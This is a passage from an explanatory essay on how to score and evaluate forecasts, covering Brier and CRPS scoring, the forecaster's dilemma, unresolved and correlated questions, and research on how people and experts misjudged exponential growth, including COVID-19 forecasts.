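*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits Siegert with a helpful way to read these numbers. Reliability is how much a forecaster's score would improve if we replaced each of her forecasts with the frequency with which the event happened when she gave that forecast. Resolution is how much better these replacements would score than the base rate. Replacing Noah's forecasts this way would improve his score by 0.0004 and make his forecasts the same as Beth's.

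Resolution differs slightly from discrimination because it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who says 100% before every non-event and 0% before every event has the highest possible resolution. He also has the worst possible reliability, but a reader could do very well by believing the opposite of what he says. Small samples can also inflate resolution. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, each group contains one case, f is always 0 or 1, and her resolution looks perfect even if she guessed at random.

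The uncertainty term explains why Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. Clara's score on coups is far lower than anyone could expect on close elections, mainly because coups are rare. Lu found that OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.135 on questions from Metaculus. Human crowds had scored 0.149 in one earlier study and 0.121 in another, so the model looks better than the crowd in the first study and worse than the crowd in the second.

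Luck also distorts scores, even when everyone answers the same questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulates a tournament with 100 questions whose true probabilities run evenly from 5% to 95%. A forecaster who knew those probabilities would average 0.1675 per question, but chance alone gives her score a standard deviation of about 0.018. Lu cites an estimate that in a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster with moderately noisy judgement would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

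### Forecasts of quantities

Many forecasts concern a number, such as next week's cases or next year's benchmark score. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the probability the forecaster gives to a value of z or less, y is the actual value, and the term in curly brackets is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. In effect, the forecaster answers a yes-or-no question at every threshold (will there be at most 500 cases? at most 501?), and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for those answers.

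Suppose weekly cases have run 100, 200, 400. One person is certain that next week's figure will be 400, another is certain it will be 800, and a third gives each value a 50% chance. The CRPS is measured in cases, and for a forecast without any spread it is the size of the error, so lower is better. If the figure is 800, the three people score 400, 0 and 100. If it is 400, they score 0, 400 and 100. The third person does better on average than either of the others, unless one of those two has good reason to be sure.

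Absolute error is a poor way to score forecasts of quantities that grow enormously. A forecast of 1.1 million cases when there are 1 million is off by 100,000, while a forecast of 100 when there are 1,000 is off by only 900, although it is much worse. Scoring the logarithm of the quantity solves this, because an error by a factor of ten then counts the same at any size.

Interval coverage is a simpler check. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside them, with about 10% below and 10% above. Someone whose 80% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes is a little overconfident. If all the misses lie above the intervals, she is also underestimating growth.

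A forecaster could get exactly 80% coverage without knowing anything, by giving absurdly wide intervals for eight questions out of ten and intervals sure to miss for the other two. The CRPS discourages this because it penalises needless width as well as misses.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists won their appeal. After the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, the press celebrated a few economists for having predicted it.

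*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if we judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened, their best strategy is always to predict disaster. In the coup example, another forecaster, Victor, might give every country a 100% chance of a coup. On the two countries that had coups, his Brier score would be a perfect 0, while Clara gets 0.25 and Beth 0.96. On all 100 countries, he would score 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1.

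The same thing happens with more plausible forecasters than Victor. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, each the sum of a signal and a larger amount of random noise. A skilled forecaster sees the signal, an uninformed one gives the overall distribution of outcomes every time without seeing it, and an extremist sees the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

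| CRPS (lower is better) | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes only | All outcomes, weighted to high thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes were so large mainly because the noise happened to be high. Nobody could have foreseen that, so even an ideal forecast looks too low in retrospect. Lerch and colleagues found that when the signal is strong enough, the skilled forecaster scores best on extreme outcomes too. But revolutions and financial crises are surely closer to the noisy case.

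The dilemma also gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who knows people will check her forecasts only after extreme events can exaggerate safely, because nobody will check her false alarms.

We can safely group cases by what the forecaster said, as Murphy's split does, but not by what happened. When Clara said 50%, coups followed half the time, so she was perfectly calibrated. But if we look only at the coups that happened, she seems to have underestimated them, because she gave each one a 50% chance.

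#### Keeping the quiet cases

The remedy is to keep every case but give more weight to the part of the scale that matters. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts a weight w(z) inside the integral:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

If w(z) is 1 above 10,000 deaths and 0 below, the score doesn't depend on whether a forecaster can tell 50 deaths from 500. It still uses the epidemics that killed hardly anyone, because a forecaster who gave them a large chance of passing 10,000 deaths gets a worse score. In the simulation, the extremist is back in last place under this score, as the table's final column shows.

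Weighting doesn't add rare events to the record, though. The skilled and uninformed forecasters get nearly the same weighted score, 0.018 and 0.019. When Lerch and colleagues tested how often various scores could identify the better of two forecasts, weighted scores generally did no better than ordinary ones, and in the far tail the plain logarithmic score did much better. Weighting is therefore useful for specifying which mistakes matter most, but it won't reveal skill if the full record is too short to show it.

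### Being right about the event and wrong about the harm

A forecaster can also have an excellent record on yes-or-no questions and miss most of what matters. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, contrast bets that pay a fixed amount with real exposures, where the loss can be almost any size. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* reproduces their example of the First World War. A few observers foresaw a war among Europe's great powers, but almost nobody expected it to kill some twenty million people.

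Suppose ten outbreaks kill 1,000 people each and an eleventh kills 10 million. Someone who predicts the first ten correctly but dismisses the eleventh is right ten times out of eleven, yet misses 99.9% of the deaths.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, works out how large the gap can be. Let P(x) be the chance that the harm exceeds x. The expected harm from events above some threshold K is then

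K · P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards

A yes-or-no forecast supplies only P(K), which is enough to calculate the first term but not the second. For thin-tailed quantities such as human height, the first term is nearly the whole answer at high thresholds. But many harms follow a power law, in which P(x) falls in proportion to 1/x^α. The full answer is then α/(α − 1) times the first term, which is 1.5 times if α is 3 and almost 8 times if α is 1.15. If α is 1 or less, the full answer is infinite in theory. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) puts α well below 1 for pandemics and wars. Death tolls can't exceed the population, so their average is finite, but a few of the largest events would dominate it.

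Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research programme identified the superforecasters, has since argued with Taleb about the implications. They also disagree about their own joint paper. Tetlock interprets it to mean that the two approaches complement each other, while Taleb interprets it to mean the opposite. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the tournaments that made the superforecasters known used questions whose answers experts had judged beforehand to be between 10% and 90% likely. They expect the benefit of selecting and training forecasters to fall towards zero as events get rarer, and they admit that nobody knows how quickly.

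Their best argument is that choosing which threats to prepare for already depends on probabilities, whether or not anyone states them. They ask what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if warning signs had raised his estimate of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask in reply what difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. The examples are compatible, because a tenfold rise in a risk can easily justify a new precaution, while a rise of two points usually can't.

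The more serious objection is about severity. Forecasters can partly meet it by answering the same question at several thresholds. In 1914, asking whether a European war would kill more than 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people would have distinguished someone who expected a short war from someone who expected a catastrophe. A few thresholds can't match an open-ended loss exactly, which, as Taleb rightly says, would take an infinite series of bets.

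### When the answer is "not yet"

Many forecasts of sudden change have deadlines that are still years away. But if a forecaster spreads her probability over future dates, each year's outcome counts for or against her forecast. Suppose that at the start of 2025, three people forecast when an AI system will first reach some milestone. The table gives their logarithmic scores if no system has reached it by the end of 2027 and if one first reaches it during 2027.

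| | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance in 2027 alone | Score if not yet | Score if it happens in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 25% | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| Middle | 20% | 10% | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Late | 2% | 1% | 0.02 | 4.61 |

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that it lies beyond some point. The score for a censored date is the negative logarithm of the total probability the forecaster gave to dates after that point. Early gave those dates a probability of 0.4, so Early's score is −ln 0.4. Lerch and colleagues discuss a general score of this kind, the censored likelihood score, which is proper.

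Three years without the event count clearly against Early but barely separate Middle from Late. If we had trusted all three equally at the start, we would now give them weights of about 18%, 37% and 45%. The wait has made Early about two and a half times less credible relative to Late. The event itself would change the weights far more. If it happened in 2027, Early would become 25 times as credible relative to Late as at the start, because the chance of the event in that year was 25% under Early and only 1% under Late.

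Leaving out unfinished questions biases scores in favor of people who expected fast progress. If a question about whether something will happen by 2030 has already resolved in 2026, it must have resolved "yes", because "no" isn't settled until the deadline. Scoring only resolved questions therefore means scoring only the events that happened, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. To include unfinished questions properly, a scorer needs each forecaster's probabilities for several dates, because a forecast of "60% by 2030" doesn't specify the probability by 2026.

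A forecaster's predicted date can also move later without her being inconsistent. If she gives an event a constant 10% chance each year, her median date is always between six and seven years away. After five years without the event, that date has moved five years later, and critics will say that she keeps moving it, even though she has applied the same forecast throughout. Each of those years adds about 0.1 to her logarithmic score. The 10% may have been too high, but the moving date doesn't show whether it was.

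### Questions that nobody will answer in time

Some questions won't resolve within a forecaster's lifetime, and others never will. For example, nobody can observe how many people would have died of COVID-19 under a policy the government didn't adopt. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose splitting accomplished forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to look hard for the truth, each forecaster's best prediction of that group's median is their own best estimate of the truth.

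Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other could agree on a number that isn't their best estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, they have to do it too to win.

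Another difficulty is that a forecaster gains nothing from a fact the other group doesn't know, so Karger and colleagues recommend large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

In one study, researchers randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, which scores them on how well they predict other people's forecasts, to ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or to a control group whose accuracy nobody would measure. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts.

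The first study is encouraging, but it could only use questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters have had years of feedback on such questions, which gives them a reason to expect accuracy from one another, but they have had no feedback on forecasts about the next century. If both groups make the same mistake about fast growth, they will predict each other very well and all be wrong. Reciprocal scoring can show that people have made an effort and what careful forecasters think, but not whether their forecasts are correct.

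### How much a forecaster should change her mind

We can find fault with a series of forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the principle that a rational person can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If she expects to be more worried next month, she should be more worried now.

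They measure movement by squaring each change in her probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, suppose her probability goes from p to r. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

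She doesn't expect r to be higher or lower than p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

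Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who followed nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. Both overreacting to news and neglecting the base rate produce this pattern. Forecasters whose probabilities moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others, so excess movement seems to be a lasting habit.

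The test has little power against a single person on a single question. If she starts at 50%, the best cutoff that Augenblick and Rabin prove in general form is a movement of 2.69 before we can reject rationality with 95% confidence, which would take 44 swings of 25 points each. (For that starting point, a more complicated proof lowers the cutoff to 2.07, or 34 swings.)

 

Someone who ignores all news also passes this test, because her movement and her fall in uncertainty are both zero. Forecasts that drift slowly in one direction for years, a common complaint about AI forecasts, need a different test.

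The test also needs probabilities for fixed dates, because a median date can move a long way when those probabilities barely change. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 49% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 51% chance that it comes after 2080. If a small piece of news reverses those numbers, her median moves by more than 50 years, although her probability for 2030 rises by only two points. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for Metaculus's AGI questions have moved from about 50 years away to about five, but we can't tell from that shift alone whether the forecasters overreacted.

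### One surprise, many misses

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI systems will pass a certain score on a mathematics test by the end of the year, and the same chance for tests of coding, science and computer use. All four happen. If the events were independent, her forecasts implied only a 0.16% chance of this, and they look terrible. But one new training method might have raised all four scores. In that case, her forecasts were consistent with up to a 20% chance of all four happening together, and her errors all came from the same mistake.

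A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information a set of related questions contains. If there are n questions and the forecaster's scores on any two of them have correlation r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, four questions are worth 1.6, and 40 questions are worth just under 2. Adding more questions of the same kind can never bring the total above 2. Forty benchmark forecasts for the same year could therefore tell us less about a forecaster than ten forecasts about unrelated subjects.

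Overlapping forecast periods cause the same trouble. If someone forecasts a year ahead every month, consecutive forecasts share eleven months, and one surprise can spoil up to twelve forecasts. Lerch and colleagues describe Diebold and Mariano's 1995 statistical test, which compares two forecasters' average scores and can allow for such overlaps when estimating how much of the difference is due to luck.

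Adding more forecasters doesn't help either. If a thousand experts all underestimate the same advance, we learn a lot about what they believed but very little about how often experts underestimate advances in general. It is better to group the questions by the development that decided them, average the scores within each group, and use the number of groups as the sample size. Grouping takes judgement, but it is usually a better judgement than treating every question as separate.

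### Comparing forecasts with simple baselines

A forecaster's score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score of a simple baseline method. The usual comparison is a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. If Beth's Brier score of 0.0196 is the baseline, Clara's score of 0.0100 gives her a skill of 49%. Noah's skill is −2%, so he would have done better to use the base rate. A fair baseline would use only past cases, whereas Beth used the exact frequency for that year, which nobody knows beforehand.

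The natural baselines for forecasts of quantities are the no-change forecast and the trend extrapolation. Suppose an epidemic causes 100 cases in its first week and 200 in its second, then growth slows and cases begin to fall. The trend extrapolation multiplies each week's cases by the latest growth factor.

| Week | Actual cases | No-change forecast | Error | Trend extrapolation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
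| 3 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| 4 | 700 | 400 | 300 | 800 | 100 |
| 5 | 800 | 700 | 100 | 1,225 | 425 |
| 6 | 650 | 800 | 150 | 914 | 264 |
| Average | | | 188 | | 197 |

The trend forecast is much more accurate than the no-change forecast while growth lasts and much less accurate at the turn, and their average errors over the four weeks are similar. An expert with an average error of 120 would have beaten both. If we had stopped scoring after week 4, she would have needed an average error below 50 to beat the trend. A forecaster who does much better than the no-change forecast during rapid growth may only have extended the trend.

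Scorers also have to choose the baseline before they know the result. Under the two AI trends described earlier, a time horizon of five hours would grow to about 54 or about 580 hours in two years. Suppose a forecaster predicts 200 hours and the result is 500. Her forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, while the slower trend was too low by a factor of more than nine and the faster one was too high by only 16%. She did better than the slower trend but worse than the faster one, so a scorer who picks the baseline after seeing the result can decide whether she appears to have skill.

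## How people judge accelerating growth

Suppose a city has 100 cases of a disease and the number doubles every three days. After six days it has 400. A straight line through those two points adds 50 cases a day and gives 1,600 on day 30, while continued doubling gives 102,400. People who forecast by extending trends say our intuitive estimates are far too close to the straight line.

Psychologists have tested people's intuitions about accelerating growth for fifty years and found that people underestimate compounding, often enormously. However, people would not necessarily forecast better by relying on compound-growth calculations.

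### Experiments on extending a series

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a pollution index (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to predict, by intuition, its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 if it kept growing at that rate. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

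The participants behaved as if they knew that the index grew by a constant factor but used one that was much too small. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that if the true factor is e^b, participants' answers fit a factor of about e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, where b is 1, a β of 0.2 means multiplying by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72. Starting from 148, that gives about 400 after five years, which is less than the 613 reached by extending a straight line through the last two values.

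In the 1978 paper, showing people more of the series didn't help. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when the series was inverted, so that the numbers fell instead of rising. About a quarter of the people who saw falling numbers extended them correctly. A newspaper could try this by reporting that one resident in 1,000 is infected, then one in 500, then one in 250.

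### Interest rates and household finance

Some of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants may have answered low because they didn't believe the pollution index would keep rising as it had. Questions about compound interest remove that possibility by stating the rate. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of Americans ten such questions, which involved comparing the values of two assets, and paid them for accuracy. Participants worked online and could use a calculator or ask a friend.

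Levy and Tasoff summarised each person's answers with a number α, which is roughly the share of the interest that she treats as compounding. At a constant rate i, she thinks that one dollar grows over T periods to

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

A person with an α of 1 accounts for compounding correctly, while one with an α of 0 ignores it and adds the same interest every period. The median was 0.6, about a third of people had an α of 0, and 96% had an α below 1. The table's last column applies the formula to the epidemic, which wasn't part of the experiment.

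| α | $100 at 5% a year, after 30 years | 100 cases, after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | $432 | 102,400 |
| 0.6 (median) | $303 | 11,395 |
| 0 (about a third of people) | $250 | 1,100 |

The median person's answer is 30% too low for the savings account and 89% too low for the epidemic. The same bias that reduces a saver's pension could therefore lead her to dismiss an outbreak entirely.

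Three-quarters of participants were exactly right when interest had only one period to accrue, so most understood the questions. Better-educated people were no less biased, and a graph designed to correct the error had no effect. Among people of similar income, education and age, those with an α of 1 had accumulated 55–90% more assets than those with an α of 0.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, had already found a similar link in American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. The surveys asked people how much they would have to repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. If the total is $1,200, the rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only until the first instalment. Someone who overlooks this may think the rate is 20%. Households that made larger errors borrowed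 more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences.

Levy and Tasoff object that this was a single unpaid question, that answering it takes several steps of arithmetic, and that the answer depends on what people believe about typical interest rates. Their own measure is better and gives a similar result for savings, which is reassuring. Both results are still correlations, though, and people who are careful with money may simply learn more about interest.

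People also don't know how much help they need. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that participants overrated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that the amount participants would pay for help with the arithmetic was hardly related to how much the help would improve their answers.

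### How the public read the coronavirus figures

The pandemic let psychologists study how people judged exponential growth they were living through. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. Participants were estimating growth that had already happened, so an expectation that it would stop can't explain the underestimate.

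*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* describes two further experiments in which some participants worked out the future number of infections in small steps. This reduced the bias, and these participants supported social distancing more than the control group did.

In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) showed people from several countries several weeks of real case counts and asked them to predict the number of cases some weeks later. Their predictions curved upwards much less than the real counts did. Participants who saw the counts as numbers were less biased than those who saw a graph.

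Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, also found that numbers worked better. On 28 March 2020, they gave Americans five weekly case totals in a table, a line graph or plain text. The average forecast for 5 April was 281,000 from the table and 263,000 from the graph, while the true figure was 341,000. People who saw the graph were nevertheless more confident. (That difference in confidence reversed in one of two later replications.)

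People may misjudge exponential growth on graphs mostly because of the vertical axis. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, steady doubling is a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people made predictions from graphs of an epidemic. Their predictions were near the target on logarithmic axes and fell furthest short on ordinary axes late in the epidemic. However, according to a study summarised in *Highlights in psychology*, people make more mistakes when describing what logarithmic graphs show, although a short maths lesson helps.

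#### Recognising exponential growth without computing it

For *The Coronavirus Exponential* (2020), Podkul, Vittert and colleagues surveyed 2,312 Americans between 27 March and 3 April. They asked half the respondents how many people would have a disease after ten days if ten people were diagnosed each day, and 73% correctly said 100. They asked the other half the same question, but with each patient also infecting ten new people the next day. Podkul and colleagues count 10 billion as the correct answer to this version, and nine in ten respondents gave a lower number. Since 10 billion is more than the world's population, some respondents may have answered low because they noticed that the correct answer was impossible.

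A second question required no arithmetic. It described someone who texts a joke to two friends, each of whom texts it to two more the next day, and so on for a week. Respondents chose which of three lines on a graph showed the joke's spread. The correct line was picked by 57%, a slower exponential curve by 32%, and a straight line by 11%. So nearly nine in ten recognised that the spread would accelerate, though many of them underestimated how much.

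The respondents who picked the right curve were no more worried about catching COVID-19 than the rest, but Banerjee and colleagues found that people with a stronger bias were less likely to follow safety advice. Fansher and colleagues found a very weak link between higher forecasts and social distancing in late March, and no link in early April. The experiment with step-by-step arithmetic is better evidence that understanding growth changes attitudes, because the researchers chose who received the help. The help changed what people said about distancing, but we don't know how much it changed their behavior.

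People also underestimate the benefit of slowing growth. If the city's cases doubled every eight days instead of every three, there would be about 1,350 on day 30 instead of 102,400. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele tested whether it helps to say that infections "double every 8 days" instead of "grow by 9% per day". The two phrases describe nearly the same growth, but a doubling time is easier to use because people can count doublings without a calculator.

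### The public against the trend line

Fansher and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer figures in a second study on 7 April. This time, the average forecast for nine days ahead was too high.

| Last figure shown | Last count | Average forecast, nine days ahead | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | about 100,000 | 270,000 | 341,000 |
| 7 April | about 400,000 | 752,000 | 678,000 |

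The change in people's errors between March and April seems to have come from the shape of the data, not from Americans learning about exponential growth from the news. Fansher and colleagues later showed new participants both sets of figures and said they came from a hypothetical country. The forecasts were again too low for the March figures and too high for the April ones. Growth was already slowing by April, and people didn't allow for enough further slowing.

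The public's average forecast was off by a little over 70,000 cases in each study, making it much more accurate than two simple baselines. The first baseline assumes that recent growth continues. The American count had grown about fourteenfold between 18 and 27 March, partly because testing had expanded, and the same growth over the next nine days would have taken it past a million by 5 April. In the second study, repeating the fourfold growth of the previous eleven days would have given about 1.2 million by 16 April. The other baseline, a forecast of no change, would have been about 240,000 too low the first time and 280,000 too low the second.

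This result somewhat overstates the public's accuracy. Averages hide individual errors, and 78% of the March forecasts for 5 April were too low. Fansher and colleagues dropped 400 of the 1,198 people in the first study for giving impossible answers, mostly predictions that the cumulative total would fall. They also excluded very high forecasts. But the remaining participants' average was much closer to the truth than a forecast that extended the recent trend.

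### Experts and the public in April 2020

The fullest comparison of experts with the public is *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021). It covers 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople, nearly all surveyed between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians and mathematical modellers, with some clinicians and epidemiologists and one virologist. Everyone forecast four quantities for the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value.

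| | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate quarter of laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Average number of ranges containing the outcome | 3 if calibrated | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

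The forecasts in the table are medians. Experts were more accurate than laypeople on every question, and being good with numbers closed only part of the gap. But the experts were badly overconfident, since their ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes.

The public's median estimate for infections was about 25 times too low. Exponential growth bias may not be the only cause, because laypeople did just as badly on the worldwide death rate, which doesn't involve compounding. Only 10% of their ranges contained the true rate, compared with 8% for infections. They seem to have thought the disease was much rarer and much deadlier than it was, perhaps because they heard about confirmed cases and not about untested mild infections. These errors partly cancelled out in their forecast of deaths.

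The experts' forecast of deaths was too low for a different reason. Britain was already in lockdown when they answered in April, and its official count was only about 41,000 at the end of August. Nearly half of the year's deaths came in a later wave. To get the total right, an expert had to foresee that wave, which meant predicting government policy and people's behaviour as much as compounding growth.

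The four questions were not fully independent tests. Nobody could count infections directly, so Recchia and colleagues estimated them by dividing deaths by an estimated death rate, and they used the same rate to score the question about deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK. The experts were also volunteers from social media giving quick answers, and government advisers with a model and a week to think may well have done better.

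### Forecasts from the first three months

The earliest public statements about COVID-19 are hard to score as forecasts. *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (Shefrin, 2020) reports that on 28 January 2020 President Trump's national security adviser told him the virus would be the biggest security threat of his presidency. In mid-February, when the United States had 15 confirmed cases, Trump said publicly that the number would soon be close to zero. Confirmed cases passed 160,000 by the end of March. But Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward on 19 March that he had wanted to play the danger down to avoid panic, so his February remark is poor evidence of what he expected.

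Forecasts by people with no such motive were often too low as well. Recchia and colleagues describe a German survey from mid-March in which the median forecast of the country's deaths for all of 2020 proved too low within 16 days. They also describe a survey of 18 American specialists in modelling infectious diseases on 16 and 17 March. Their combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the United States would have between 10,500 and 81,500 reported cases on 29 March. There were 139,061, a higher number than 15 of the 18 had thought plausible.

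The same specialists did better on a harder question, how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020. Their 80% range went up to 1.2 million and contained the eventual figure of 379,705. This forecast succeeded where their forecast for the next two weeks had failed because its range was much wider. In early May, similar experts gave a median of 256,000 for the same question, and Metaculus users gave 197,000. Both medians were much too low, although both groups' ranges contained the outcome.

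### Missed turning points

A month after the modellers underestimated the rise, a prominent forecast overestimated how quickly deaths would decline. On 15 April, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington projected that COVID-19 would have killed 60,308 Americans by early August, with almost no deaths after 5 May. The actual toll passed 150,000 in July. The institute had fitted its curves to deaths in places such as Wuhan, Italy and Spain, where outbreaks had risen steeply and then fallen.

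The forecast failed partly because the conditions it assumed did not hold. The institute's director had warned on 12 April that reopening the economy too soon would lead to more deaths. Many states reopened in early May, and the institute raised its projection to 134,475 deaths. But that doesn't excuse the forecast's stated confidence. Shefrin finds that the actual count was within the April forecast's 95% range on 85.6% of days and calls this slight overconfidence. That seems generous, because the count started inside the range but then left it for good.

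Forecasters have raised false alarms about epidemics too. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, only 37% of published predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Recchia and colleagues note that four of the seven predictions researchers classed as best-case scenarios were still too high. Overconfident forecasters can therefore overestimate as well as underestimate.

Critics can also be too quick to call an alarm false. In early April 2020, the economists Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt estimated that COVID-19 would eventually kill between 500,000 and 1.5 million Americans, depending on how strong containment was. Shefrin, writing when the toll was a little over 200,000, called their work unrealistically pessimistic. The official toll passed one million in 2022.

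Turning points are hard to forecast partly because people respond to the danger. In the doubling example, suppose residents see the 400 cases on day 6 and start staying at home, so that cases now double every eight days. Cases will double three more times by day 30, reaching 3,200. The person who drew a straight line and predicted 1,600 was too low by a factor of two, while the person who understood exponential growth and predicted 102,400 was too high by a factor of 32.

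People's response to a forecast can make it wrong. A frightening projection may persuade people to stay at home, and critics will then say it was exaggerated. A comforting one can have the opposite effect. Shefrin suggests that the April projection encouraged states to reopen early, which then made it wrong, though he doesn't show that they would have stayed closed without it. In late March, the White House cited a forecast of 2.2 million American deaths without containment. Containment followed, so the lower death toll doesn't show that the forecast was a false alarm.

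### Failing to compute growth and doubting that it will last

A person may give a low forecast because she can't work out what compounding implies, or because she expects the growth to slow. Only the first is an arithmetic mistake. The questions about interest rates isolate this mistake well because they state the rate, and the answers leave little doubt that most people make it. The estimates of past coronavirus cases also suggest this, although some participants may not have known the figures.

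Most of the forecasting experiments can't separate the two causes. Wagenaar and Sagaria's correct answer of 22,000 requires pollution to rise about 150-fold in five years, which a sensible person might doubt. Fansher and colleagues acknowledge that expecting exponential growth to slow can be reasonable, and Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, concede something similar in a footnote about the long run.

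Exponential growth bias is also a poor explanation for experts' errors. The 18 American modellers knew how to compound a growth rate. They were uncertain about how fast the virus was spreading and how many cases the new tests would find, and they made their ranges too narrow. Likewise, a sceptic about AI may know how long a time horizon would be after six more doublings but expect only two, so telling her about the bias doesn't address her reasons for doubt.

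Researchers could separate the causes by asking each person both what the value would be if growth continued at the present rate and what value she expects. Someone who sees 400 cases on day 6 and answers 102,400 and 3,200 has no exponential growth bias. Her second answer depends on when she expects growth to slow, and we can judge that forecast only by comparing it with how long such growth has usually lasted.

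## How well technological trends have been forecast

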